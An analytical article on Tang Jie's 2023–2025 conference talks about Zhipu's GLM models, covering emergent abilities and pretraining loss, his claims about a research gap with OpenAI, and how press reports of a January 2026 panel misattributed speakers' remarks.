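# Tang Jie's conference talks on large models, 2023–2025

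## Tang Jie, Zhipu and the surviving record of the talks

Tang Jie (唐杰) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a founder of Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM family of language models. Between 2023 and 2025 he gave a series of talks on where such models were heading, how far Chinese research lagged behind OpenAI, and what might happen if machines matched or surpassed people. Several of the slide decks are still on his university web pages. Tang was building the models he talked about, which makes the decks valuable but also means they need careful reading.

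### From data mining to GLM

Tang worked in data mining before he turned to large models. His best-known early work is AMiner, a system for finding researchers and their papers, which his Tsinghua team launched in 2006. He still belongs to the university's Knowledge Engineering Group. He writes on his homepage that he now puts all his efforts into artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the aim of "teaching machines to think like humans".

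An early result was Wu Dao 2.0, released in June 2021. Tang led the project while vice director of academics at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with a team of more than a hundred researchers. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* described it as the largest language model in the world, at 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that are set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. The tenfold ratio overstates Wu Dao's advantage, though, because the model reached its size through a "mixture of experts" design, which passes any given word through only part of the network. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every word.

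The next big project, GLM-130B, was smaller and dense, meaning that all 130 billion parameters work on every word, whether Chinese or English. In *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, slides for a data-mining conference in late 2023, Tang described eight months of random hardware failures and repeatedly unstable training runs between December 2021 and July 2022. The group had to make its software work on Nvidia chips and on three Chinese alternatives. By March 2023, according to the same slides, about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries had asked to use the model for research. Tang's homepage says the model was trained on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in *ChatGLM*, a Chinese deck from around the spring of 2023, he gave 200 billion Chinese and 200 billion English tokens. Either one figure is wrong or they count different things.

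The letters GLM stand for General Language Model, originally the name of a training method. OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Tang's group instead blanked out stretches of text and trained the model to regenerate them, word by word, from the surrounding text. Tang repeatedly showed the same small table in his slides to explain why. In it, he rated GPT as good at free writing, Google's BERT as good at understanding text, Google's T5 as good at producing text from a given input, such as a document to summarise, and GLM as good at all three.

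The ChatGLM line of chatbots followed in March 2023. Tang's group released a small version, ChatGLM-6B, for free. It has 6.2 billion parameters and needs only 6 gigabytes of memory when compressed, and it passed ten million downloads within the year. Outsiders could use the 130-billion-parameter version only through a paid interface. GLM-4 came out in January 2024 and GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025) called the GLM-4.5 release a significant step towards AGI.

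### Professor and founder

Zhipu grew out of the same Tsinghua group. TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025) dates its founding to 2019. The company now uses the name Z.ai abroad and listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Tang is its chief scientist, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive.

The laboratory and the company are hard to separate. THUDM, the Tsinghua group's account on a model-sharing site, includes the sentence "We build the ChatGLM family of LLMs", and Zhipu also sells ChatGLM. In *GLM: 从大模型看AGI的发展* ("GLM: the development of AGI seen from large models"), a 2024 slide deck in Chinese, Tang credited Zhipu with the computing power for ChatGLM's training. His academic keynotes also advertised Zhipu's products. *ChatGLM: An Alternative to ChatGPT*, from the 2023 International Semantic Web Conference (ISWC), lists prices per thousand tokens for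 three versions of the model. In *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, his slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR in May 2024, Tang offered the audience ten million free tokens and ended with a recruitment address at Zhipu.

All of this is public and fairly common in the field. It matters when Tang compares models, because Tang has a competing product and some say in the choice of tests. For example, Tang co-wrote AlignBench, a test of how well models handle Chinese requests. *智谱AI技术开放日*, Zhipu AI's deck for its developer day on 16 January 2024, uses it in comparing GLM-4 with GPT-4. The scores may be fair, but they deserve less weight than results from outside evaluators, such as the Stanford group whose tests of GLM-130B Tang also showed.

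Tang's statements are more credible when they are unfavourable to Zhipu. When he told an audience that Chinese research trailed OpenAI, he was talking down his own product. But describing a gap can also help someone who wants support for closing it, and the spring 2023 deck calls for China to urgently build very large models centred on Chinese.

Introductions to Tang sometimes mention both his academic and company roles in a single paragraph. Tsinghua University's programme for a seminar on 13 November 2025, *AI 赋能科研教学研讨会* (2025) ("Seminar on AI for research and teaching"), introduced him as a chair professor, director of the university's foundation-model research centre and founder of Zhipu. The introduction ended with the claim that the newest GLM models had been upgraded to compete with GPT-5.

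### The vocabulary of the slides

In *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"), a 2023 slide deck in Chinese, Tang compared building a language model to an upbringing. He likened pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large collection of documents to predict missing or upcoming text, to reading books. He compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of good answers, to getting an education. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model is trained on people's ratings of its answers, was his equivalent of learning to fit into society.

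Pretraining loss measures how well the reading went. For a model that predicts the next token, it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave equal probability to 50,000 possible tokens would score about 10.8, using natural logarithms. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Tang came to rely on this measure when he talked about scaling because it needs no exam questions and so can track learning before a model can do anything useful.

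Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means a system that matches people across most mental tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Tang's homepage refers to machines that think like humans, which is no more exact. In his ICLR slides, Tang distinguishes AGI from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which exceeds human ability.

The Chinese word *duiqi* (对齐), literally "to line things up", is harder to translate. In AI safety it means "alignment", making a model act on human intentions and values, but in ordinary business Chinese it also means drawing level with a competitor. Tang used both senses in the 2023 deck on cognitive intelligence. The first-year goal in his ten-year plan is to *duiqi* OpenAI, and the bullet below it shows that he meant matching ChatGPT's functions. The literal translation, "align with OpenAI", would wrongly suggest cooperation. Elsewhere in the deck, "intent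 *duiqi*" describes the training that gets GLM to produce what the user wanted.

His English slides contain a good example of that second sense. Neither GPT-3 nor GLM-130B would give a satisfying answer when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, unless the instructions were carefully worded. The models had the knowledge, but pretraining had not taught them to do as they were asked. "Superalignment", which appears in the slides from late 2023, extends this sense to systems more capable than people.

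### Which talks survive, and in what form

The 2023 deck on cognitive intelligence has no event or date on it, but it is most likely from early autumn. It contains a screenshot of a model ranking from 1 August 2023 and covers Relay Diffusion, an image generator that Tang dates to September in later slides. It leaves out ChatGLM3 and the image-reading model CogVLM, both prominent in his decks by November. It is not known where he gave the talk or whether he gave it more than once.

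The spring deck does not name its event either. The newest rivals it covers are GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie Bot, both from March 2023. The later talks are easier to identify. Tang's homepage lists the 2024 Chinese deck as his keynote at CKDD'24, and the deck covers a video model from July 2024, so the talk cannot be much earlier than that. ICLR's official listing, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, confirms the invited talk of 9 May 2024. Tang also gave a keynote on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua and Zhipu, which falls outside the main period but is important as a later check. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers the summit.

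| Date | Venue | Title (in English) | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023, probably | Unknown | ChatGLM: some thoughts, from 100 billion parameters to open source | Slides |
| Early autumn 2023, probably | Unknown | Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models | Slides, with gaps |
| November 2023 | ISWC, Athens | ChatGLM: An Alternative to ChatGPT | Slides |
| December 2023 | ICDM (data mining), Shanghai | From GLM-130B to ChatGLM | Slides, one marked for a panel discussion |
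| 9 May 2024 | ICLR, Vienna | The ChatGLM's Road to AGI | Slides and abstract |
| May 2024 | WWW (web research), Singapore | Not known | Mentions in later slides and a biography |
| Second half of 2024, probably | CKDD | GLM: the development of AGI seen from large models | Slides |
| 13 November 2025 | Tsinghua seminar | Same title as at CKDD | Programme with abstract and biography |
| 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next, Beijing | Keynote | Transcript |

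Some obvious venues are missing because nothing confirms that Tang spoke there in these years. One is CNCC, the China Computer Federation's annual congress. Another is the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology meeting in Beijing, which appears in the 2023 deck only as the place where the science ministry released a ranking that put ChatGLM-6B first for open-source influence.

At other events the speaker was Zhang Peng. Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024) reports that he called the price war among model makers abnormal at the World AI Conference on 4 July 2024 and predicted that it would not last. Press accounts of the January 2024 developer day also quote Zhang, and the company's deck for that day names no speaker. At ICLR in May 2024, Tang gave his invited talk, and Zhang's *Zhipu GLM* presented the company's models in a separate session for exhibitors.

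Tang's ICLR slides include rounded versions of the scores in Zhipu's January deck for GLM-4's use of tools such as web search. From that talk on, it is fair to hold Tang responsible for those numbers, but not for Zhang's accompanying sales pitch.

### What slides can prove

A slide deck on Tang's own web page is good evidence that he showed an audience a claim, or at least meant to, with that wording and those charts. It is much weaker evidence of what he said aloud, because he may have skipped a slide, qualified it or made a joke of it.

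Tang may not have written the sentence about a "generation gap" with OpenAI that appears in his decks. The same sentence appears in *ChatGLM* (Dong, 2023), a set of slides by Dong Yuxiao, a colleague in the same Tsinghua group. Those slides date from July 2023, before Tang's deck on cognitive intelligence took its final form. The sentence later appears untranslated in Tang's mostly English slides for ICDM. Because the group shared this wording, it is better evidence of a shared view than of something Tang composed for a particular talk.

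In the posted file of the cognitive-intelligence deck, the slide numbers jump from 47 to 56, just before the part about the future. Tang may have hidden slides 48 to 55 before exporting the file, and it is unclear whether the audience saw them.

Speakers write abstracts in advance, so an abstract can list subjects that the talk leaves out. The ICLR abstract listed a history of AI "from the angle of China" and a discussion of the risks of AGI. The slides contain no such history and little about risk beyond a diagram with the words "Super Alignment" and "AI Security", though Tang may have covered both subjects without slides. The abstract for the November 2025 seminar is even less reliable. It describes GPT-4, GPT-4o and Sora as OpenAI's recent releases, and mentions GPT-5 only in the biography below. Tang or someone at the university most likely reused a text from 2024, so the abstract is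 poor evidence of his views at the end of 2025.

Only the January 2026 keynote has a transcript. It came from Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology influencer's account, and English readers know it through ChinaTalk. The transcript includes asides and qualifications that slides can't capture, but Tang was speaking at an event his own company co-hosted, two days after its shares began trading.

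## What Tang said about scaling

In 2023 Tang argued that language models need about 100 billion parameters before some of their most useful abilities appear. A year later he was measuring progress by pretraining loss, which a laboratory can lower with more data as well as a bigger model. By January 2026 he was calling plain scaling the "dumbest way" to improve a model, though he added that it still worked.

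### Why 100 billion?

Two slides in the 2023 deck on cognitive intelligence are headed "Why 100B scale?" (为什么千亿大规模). The idea behind them came from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Tang then listed models above 100 billion parameters: OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion), Google's LaMDA (137 billion) and PaLM (540 billion), Microsoft's Turing-NLG (530 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion, though the slide has 260). The list is good evidence that rich laboratories were building models this large, but not that they had to. Tang's own GLM-130B was also just above the 100 billion threshold. He compared the growth of models to the growth of the brain from early apes to modern humans, during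 which tools and language appeared, but said he was "not an expert on this topic at all".

As evidence from his own models, Tang gave the same three prompts to GLM-130B and the smaller GLM-10B, which has 10 billion parameters. The first was about the price of five *jin* of watermelon at 10 yuan a *jin* (half a kilogram). GLM-130B answered 50 yuan and GLM-10B answered 30. The second was about the total price of two *jin* of apples at 10 yuan a *jin* and three of watermelon at 5. GLM-130B wrote out the sum and got 35, while GLM-10B answered 30 again. The third was about cola spilled on a table. GLM-130B suggested a cloth, then a wet cloth, then a dry one. GLM-10B suggested clearing the table, wiping it with a wet cloth and then wiping it twice with alcohol, which is more elaborate but would work.

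Two sums are weak evidence, and the slide does not give the number of prompts Tang tried or how often each model answered correctly. If each model could solve half of all such sums, this exact result would occur one time in sixteen, so anyone who tried a few dozen pairs of sums could find it. GLM-130B was probably much better at arithmetic, but even so, distinguishing a sudden jump from a steady climb takes scores from many models between these two sizes.

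### The mirage objection

At ICLR in May 2024, Tang presented the main objection himself. He devoted a slide to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a prize-winning 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, which argued that the jumps can come from how researchers score the tests.

In an invented example, an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. With partial credit for each digit, the jump would disappear.

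The second problem, on Tang's next slide, was that smaller models could also do well on the supposedly emergent tasks. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to mathematics, with less than a tenth of the parameters. Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better. The result was evidence against the claim that a model needed at least 100 billion parameters to do well. Tang asked the audience whether they still believed in emergence, and then gave his own group's answer.

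### Loss in place of size

That answer came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which Tang had co-written. The paper starts from the fact that a large model trained on less text can reach the same pretraining loss as a smaller model trained on more. Loss should therefore be a better guide than size to how much a model has learned.

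The group trained three models from scratch, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. It trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion, using the same mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, the group saved a copy of the model and tested it on 12 benchmarks, six in each language. The benchmarks covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and mathematical word problems.

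On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The exceptions were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the school maths problems of GSM8K in both English and Chinese. On all four, the models scored no better than chance until their loss came down to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Chance on MMLU is 25%, because each question has four options. (One of Tang's slides has performance climbing "as the loss increases", which is a slip for "decreases".)

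Model size made no visible difference once loss was equal. At a loss of about 2.0, two of the models had indistinguishable scores on a trivia test, though one was several times larger. The group also trained 28 smaller models, each on its own fixed amount of text, because laboratories lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, so a half-trained copy from a long run is not quite the same as a finished model. These 28 models fell on the same curves. None was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks.

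Du and colleagues found much the same pattern in Meta's published charts for LLaMA models of 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Those charts cover only question answering and common sense, so they support the link between loss and performance but have no bearing on the threshold.

To answer Schaeffer's objection, the group rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that change smoothly. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, showed the same turning point. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all four options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but only to the level of a uniform guess, so the early gains don't support Schaeffer's objection. Giving every option 25% produces a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold.

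So the turning point on the two exams is probably real. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues report the smooth measures only for the exams. All-or-nothing marking could also do the most to create a false jump on GSM8K, since a model has to get a chain of steps right to earn any credit.

### The formula

Tang showed the result as a formula. With scores rescaled so that chance is zero, performance on an emergent ability is:

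f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η (eta) is the threshold, and f is some function that rises as loss falls. Du and colleagues then bring in a standard scaling law for models that train on a fixed amount of data:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is the number of parameters. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The ability appears once L drops below η, and solving for the size at which L equals η gives:

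N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

As an invented example, let L∞ = 1.8, η = 2.2, α = 0.5 and N₀ = 1 billion. Then η − L∞ is 0.4, and 0.4 to the power of −2 is 6.25, so the ability appears at 6.25 billion parameters. A researcher who tested models of 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters would see the ability only in the largest, and could mistake a threshold in loss for a threshold in size.

The required model size depends heavily on the data, though. If more text brought L∞ down to 1.6, 2.8 billion parameters would be enough. If L∞ were 2.0, the model would need 25 billion, and at 2.2 or above no model would be large enough. So the 2024 result still supports emergence, but not the 2023 argument for 100 billion parameters. The group's own 6-billion-parameter model passed the threshold.

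Nobody knows why the threshold is at 2.2, or why four such different tests share it. Du and colleagues suggest that the four are harder than the rest, since another multiple-choice reading test has a similar format to MMLU but no threshold. They also note that average loss covers every kind of document, so a model may have mastered some patterns, such as addition, while it is still bad at others. The 2.2 figure doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how that text is split into tokens. The group also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, the design of Tang's earlier Wu Dao 2.0.

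The formula can't predict new abilities, because researchers have to see an ability appear before they can fill in η. Du and colleagues write that larger scales may bring no further tipping points and that nobody should read the paper as a push for bigger models. Tang's slides leave out these cautions and continue under the heading "Toward AGI".

### After DeepSeek

In early 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that surprised its rivals. Tang described the effect on Zhipu at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, so hindsight may have influenced his account. According to Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie on DeepSeek*, he said that the release had "profoundly shocked a great number of people". He had begun to think that even if Zhipu did everything well, it might only match DeepSeek at chat, perhaps with a little more personalisation. He thought the chat paradigm might be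 "nearing its limit", and that the next one might be AI that carries out particular tasks for people.

Zhipu therefore combined coding, reasoning and agent skills (taking actions through software) in GLM-4.5. In ChinaTalk's translation of the keynote, Tang admits that the model still fell short. When users asked it to program a version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, the results were full of bugs. To fix this, Zhipu collected a large number of programming environments and trained the model in them by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a computer could check. This was still scaling, but in terms of Tang's earlier comparison with an upbringing, Zhipu was now giving the model more practice instead of more books.

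The headlines stated Tang's claims more firmly than he did. Deep News's full headline credits DeepSeek with "ushering in" the new paradigm of AI that takes action, but in the article DeepSeek represents the existing paradigm, which might be running out, and AI that takes action is Tang's guess at what should replace it. His "perhaps" is also missing. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, by the journalist Du Zhihang (2026), presents a possibility as fact in its headline, though the article itself describes the boom as "nearing" its limits. ChinaTalk cut the Chinese transcript by half, and its version of the keynote omits the DeepSeek passage.

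Tang's remarks on scaling were more balanced than the coverage suggests. In the keynote he said that Zhipu would probably keep scaling. He distinguished "scaling the known", which means adding data and probing for the ceiling, from "scaling the unknown", which means looking for undiscovered paradigms. He also wanted models to do more to improve themselves, by criticising their own output and learning what they could do better.

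In the panel discussion, he roughly estimated that training data had grown from 10 to 30 terabytes in early 2025 and might reach 100. But he said a company could spend one or two billion (he gave no currency) on that and get very little back. Reinforcement learning, in his view, also still brought gains, but smaller ones than before. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the amount of intelligence gained per unit of investment, and said that a new paradigm would "definitely" emerge in 2026, perhaps from continual learning, memory or multimodality.

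Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reported the new measure and described brute force as "losing its edge". Tang said something close to that, but the summary omits that in the same answer he said scaling brings gains and raises the upper bound of intelligence.

Tang's 2026 point about cost is consistent with his 2024 formula, which has diminishing returns built in. With the invented constants above, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers loss by 0.68. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.22, and the one after that by 0.07. In 2024 Tang emphasized the thresholds that a model might cross as its loss falls.

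### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls this loss log-perplexity, but it is the same quantity as L. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training.

Two days later, the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures by release date, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Equivalently, the probability that a model typically gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

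The figures up to the end of 2025 are consistent with Tang's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

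That example also limits the 2024 result. Du and colleagues found that equal loss meant equal performance, but they tested models straight out of pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

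The figures from 2026 fit Tang's claim less well. If pretraining in general was running out of returns, OpenAI's loss should not have started to fall seven times faster a month after he spoke. Under the scaling law above, loss should fall more slowly each year even if a laboratory makes its models ten times larger every year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the chart confirms his title, but he would still like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. I think that change matters a great deal here.

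Without that version, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company used more resources or used them more efficiently, which is the difference Tang's "intelligence efficiency" is about.

Measurement may account for part of the bend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o's change in how text is split into tokens. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a drop in 2026 unless the method changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

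LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, which fits this timing. If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects that backlog and is a poor guide to what the next billion in spending will buy.

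If that explanation is correct, Tang was right that better methods had to come before more computing power would improve models again, but wrong about where the next advance would come from. He had told people to look to continual learning, memory and multimodality, while the gain on OpenAI's chart came from predicting the next token, the oldest part of the training recipe.

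## What Tang said about the gap with OpenAI

In his 2023 slides, Tang described OpenAI as a generation ahead. In 2024 he showed scores on which Zhipu's GLM-4 nearly matched GPT-4, and in January 2026 he said the gap might be widening. These statements conflict less than they seem to because he wasn't always talking about the same gap. A laboratory can score lower on a given test, reach the same scores months or years later, or do well on both counts while still working from ideas that someone else had first.

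In a 2024 deck, Tang reported that Stanford's tests had found GLM-130B level with GPT-3 on accuracy and toxicity, and the best of all the models on robustness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success rate). By these scores there was almost no gap with GPT-3, but his timelines date GPT-3 to May 2020 and GLM-130B to August 2022, 27 months later, and OpenAI had been the one to show that models of this size were worth building.

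### The generation gap

The second slide of Tang's ICDM deck from December 2023 has the heading "Open AI is leading the research on AGI". On the next slide he wrote, in Chinese, that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a *daicha* (代差, "generation gap") in "our" research on large models, which implies that OpenAI was a generation ahead. "Our" could mean his Tsinghua group or China as a whole.

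The sentence is about research, and Tang's evidence was the appearance of two products rather than a test on which GLM had lost to them. He probably meant that the ideas were coming from OpenAI. His target of matching OpenAI within a year, from another 2023 deck, makes more sense as a claim about time, because a follower can copy a product's functions fairly quickly once someone has shown that they are possible.

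### Pairing the products

Tang softened the concession with a list he repeated in his talks, pairing OpenAI's products with those of Zhipu and Tsinghua: ChatGPT with ChatGLM for conversation, DALL·E with CogView for making pictures from text, Codex with CodeGeeX for writing code, and WebGPT with WebGLM for answering questions using a search engine. In late 2023 the last pair was GPT-4V, which could read images, and GLM-4V, which was still "on the way". By the ICLR talk in May 2024, GLM-4V existed, and Tang had added a pair for customised chatbots, OpenAI's GPTs and Zhipu's GLMs.

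The list has no dates, but Tang's other slides give most of them. The last two rows below come from his timelines, where he placed the two families of models one above the other.

| OpenAI | Zhipu and Tsinghua | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E, January 2021 | CogView, May 2021 | 4 |
| Codex, July 2021 | CodeGeeX, September 2022 | 14 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | ChatGLM, March 2023 | 4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GLM-4, January 2024 | 10 |
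| Sora (video), February 2024 | CogVideoX, July 2024 | 5 |

The pairs are good evidence of breadth. Few groups were building chatbots, image generators, coding models and video models at the same time, and Tang could cite papers at leading conferences for most of his models. The delays were often short, though they didn't shrink steadily over time.

But a pair shows only that both products exist, not which is better or whether the public can use them. When Zhipu released a version of CogVideoX for anyone to download, OpenAI had demonstrated Sora but not released it, so Zhipu was ahead on availability.

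The list also makes Zhipu look more like a follower than it was, because it starts from OpenAI's catalogue and Zhipu could at best match every entry. At ICLR, Tang demonstrated a model that operates a phone, with the request to switch the display to light mode. The list has no row for this model, although OpenAI did not release a comparable agent until January 2025.

### GLM-4 against GPT-4

At ICLR, Tang also compared the two companies' models. Both could browse the web, run Python code, and make "function calls", in which the model picks a piece of software and fills in its inputs.

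| Test | GPT-4 with tools | GLM-4 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 67.1 | 78.1 |
| Function calls, Chinese | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Function calls, English | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.7 | 91.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| Math23K (Chinese word problems) | 88.4 | 88.5 |

Tang named no outside tester on the slide, and Zhipu had shown the tool-use scores at its developer day in January, so the company almost certainly ran the tests itself. Most of the differences are tiny. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a gap of 1.1 points is about 15 problems, which can come from chance or the wording of the prompt.

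The 11-point lead on web search is harder to dismiss, but Tang didn't say how many questions were asked or in what language. Language could matter a lot, since GLM-4 did better than GPT-4 on function calls in Chinese and worse in English. The table supports the claim that GLM-4 was about as good as GPT-4 at using tools for these tasks. It doesn't cover writing, general knowledge or long reasoning without tools.

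Tang also asked GLM-4V and GPT-4V to explain the same joke, a picture of a student's handwriting getting worse during an exam until it looks like a heart monitor trace. Both models explained the joke correctly. GLM-4V described the messy middle page as a continuation of the essay on global warming, while GPT-4V described it as something about a maths class. It is a nice demonstration, but a single example that Tang chose.

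Zhipu's Zhang Peng had made the broader claim at the developer day that GLM-4 was close to GPT-4 overall. "Close" is a fair description of the results in Tang's table, but it omits that GPT-4 was by then ten months old.

### A gap and parity in the same deck

On the third slide of the Chinese deck from the second half of 2024, Tang repeated the sentence about a generation gap. Eight slides later, under the heading "International influence", he wrote that the GLM-4 version of 20 May 2024 matched GPT-4 Turbo in general ability, instruction following, Chinese, code, mathematics and safety.

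The old sentence seems to have been kept deliberately rather than left in by oversight, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were no longer news by then. In the ICDM deck, the sentence and the product pairs were on separate slides. Here they were together, with new Chinese labels for each type of product, and whoever made these changes presumably read the sentence and kept it. Tang had also left it out of his slides for the international audience at ICLR a few months earlier, which suggests that he was choosing when to use it.

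Both claims can be true if the parity is in scores and the generation gap is in research. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about six months before the date of the GLM-4 version that Tang compared with it. A week before that date, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4 Turbo as its flagship with GPT-4o. Zhipu could therefore match an existing model's test scores and still be waiting to see what it would have to match next. That reading is consistent with the word "research" in Tang's sentence, but he didn't say so on the slides, and an audience could easily have taken the parity claim as the news and the gap as modesty.

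### What Tang said in January 2026

Little survives of what Tang said in 2025, and his account of the year comes from his AGI-Next keynote. He recalled the release of GLM-4.5 and said that "on that particular day, we were in front". He meant ahead of Chinese rivals such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, not OpenAI.

Tang was much gloomier about the gap with the United States. He said some people had concluded from the recent Chinese open-source releases that China had overtaken America. In ChinaTalk's translation, he replied that "our gap might still be widening", because most American models were closed, and that Chinese developers were releasing open models "to make ourselves feel good".

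This argument has a flaw, because outsiders can pay to use a closed model and measure how good it is, even though its parameters are secret. The comparison leaves out only models that nobody outside the company can use. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes Tang as saying that the United States has many models it has not released. An argument based on those models is stronger, though hard to check from outside. OpenAI's later chart of pretraining loss included an internal model, so such models exist, but that doesn't establish that the gap was growing in January.

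In the panel discussion afterwards, Tang said there was "indeed a gap in research" between the two countries, especially in companies' AI laboratories. Geopolitechs translates the remark as a gap in "foundational research". Both versions are close to what he had written in 2023.

### Whose 20%?

The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel for the probability that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, thought it was "quite high". Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, hesitated until Li pressed him for a number, then said 20%, which he called very optimistic. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave no number, and neither did Tang in either English transcript.

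Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much and spent much of it on next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve existing customers. Yao worried more that too few people were willing to bet on an unproven method, though he thought Chinese teams could master almost any method once someone had proved that it worked.

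Tang answered the other half of Li's question, about what China would need. He praised researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s for taking risks and suggested the government could help free them from routine delivery work. He also called for persistence, saying that "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us".

Several reports blurred these differences. eWeek said researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance at under 20%, but the same article reported that Tencent's Yao thought the leading company could well be Chinese. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) likewise attributed the pessimism to officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu together. It also reported an analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. That would be a reason to stress the gap, although Tang, whose company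 was newly listed, also had a reason to play it down.

Du wrote in Caixin that the gap remained wide and could even expand, attributing this warning to "speakers" in general. Later in the article, Du named Tang as saying that China had not caught up with the best closed models and risked falling further behind. Du's account turns a guess about the present into a warning about the year ahead. The article omits Lin's 20% figure, so readers could not mistake it for Tang's.

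Other reports got the attribution right. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, attributed the probability to Lin and the comment about the widening gap to Tang, as did The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* also credited Lin with the number. All three reports have Lin putting the chance below 20%, but he says 20% in both transcripts. The difference may come from translation. GDN Online focused on Tang's praise for young risk-takers, which most of the other coverage played down.

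### Where GLM stood later in 2026

By June, Tang sounded different. Elon Musk had written on X that China would probably have a rival to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, reasonably inferred that he meant before the end of the year, but Tang named no date.

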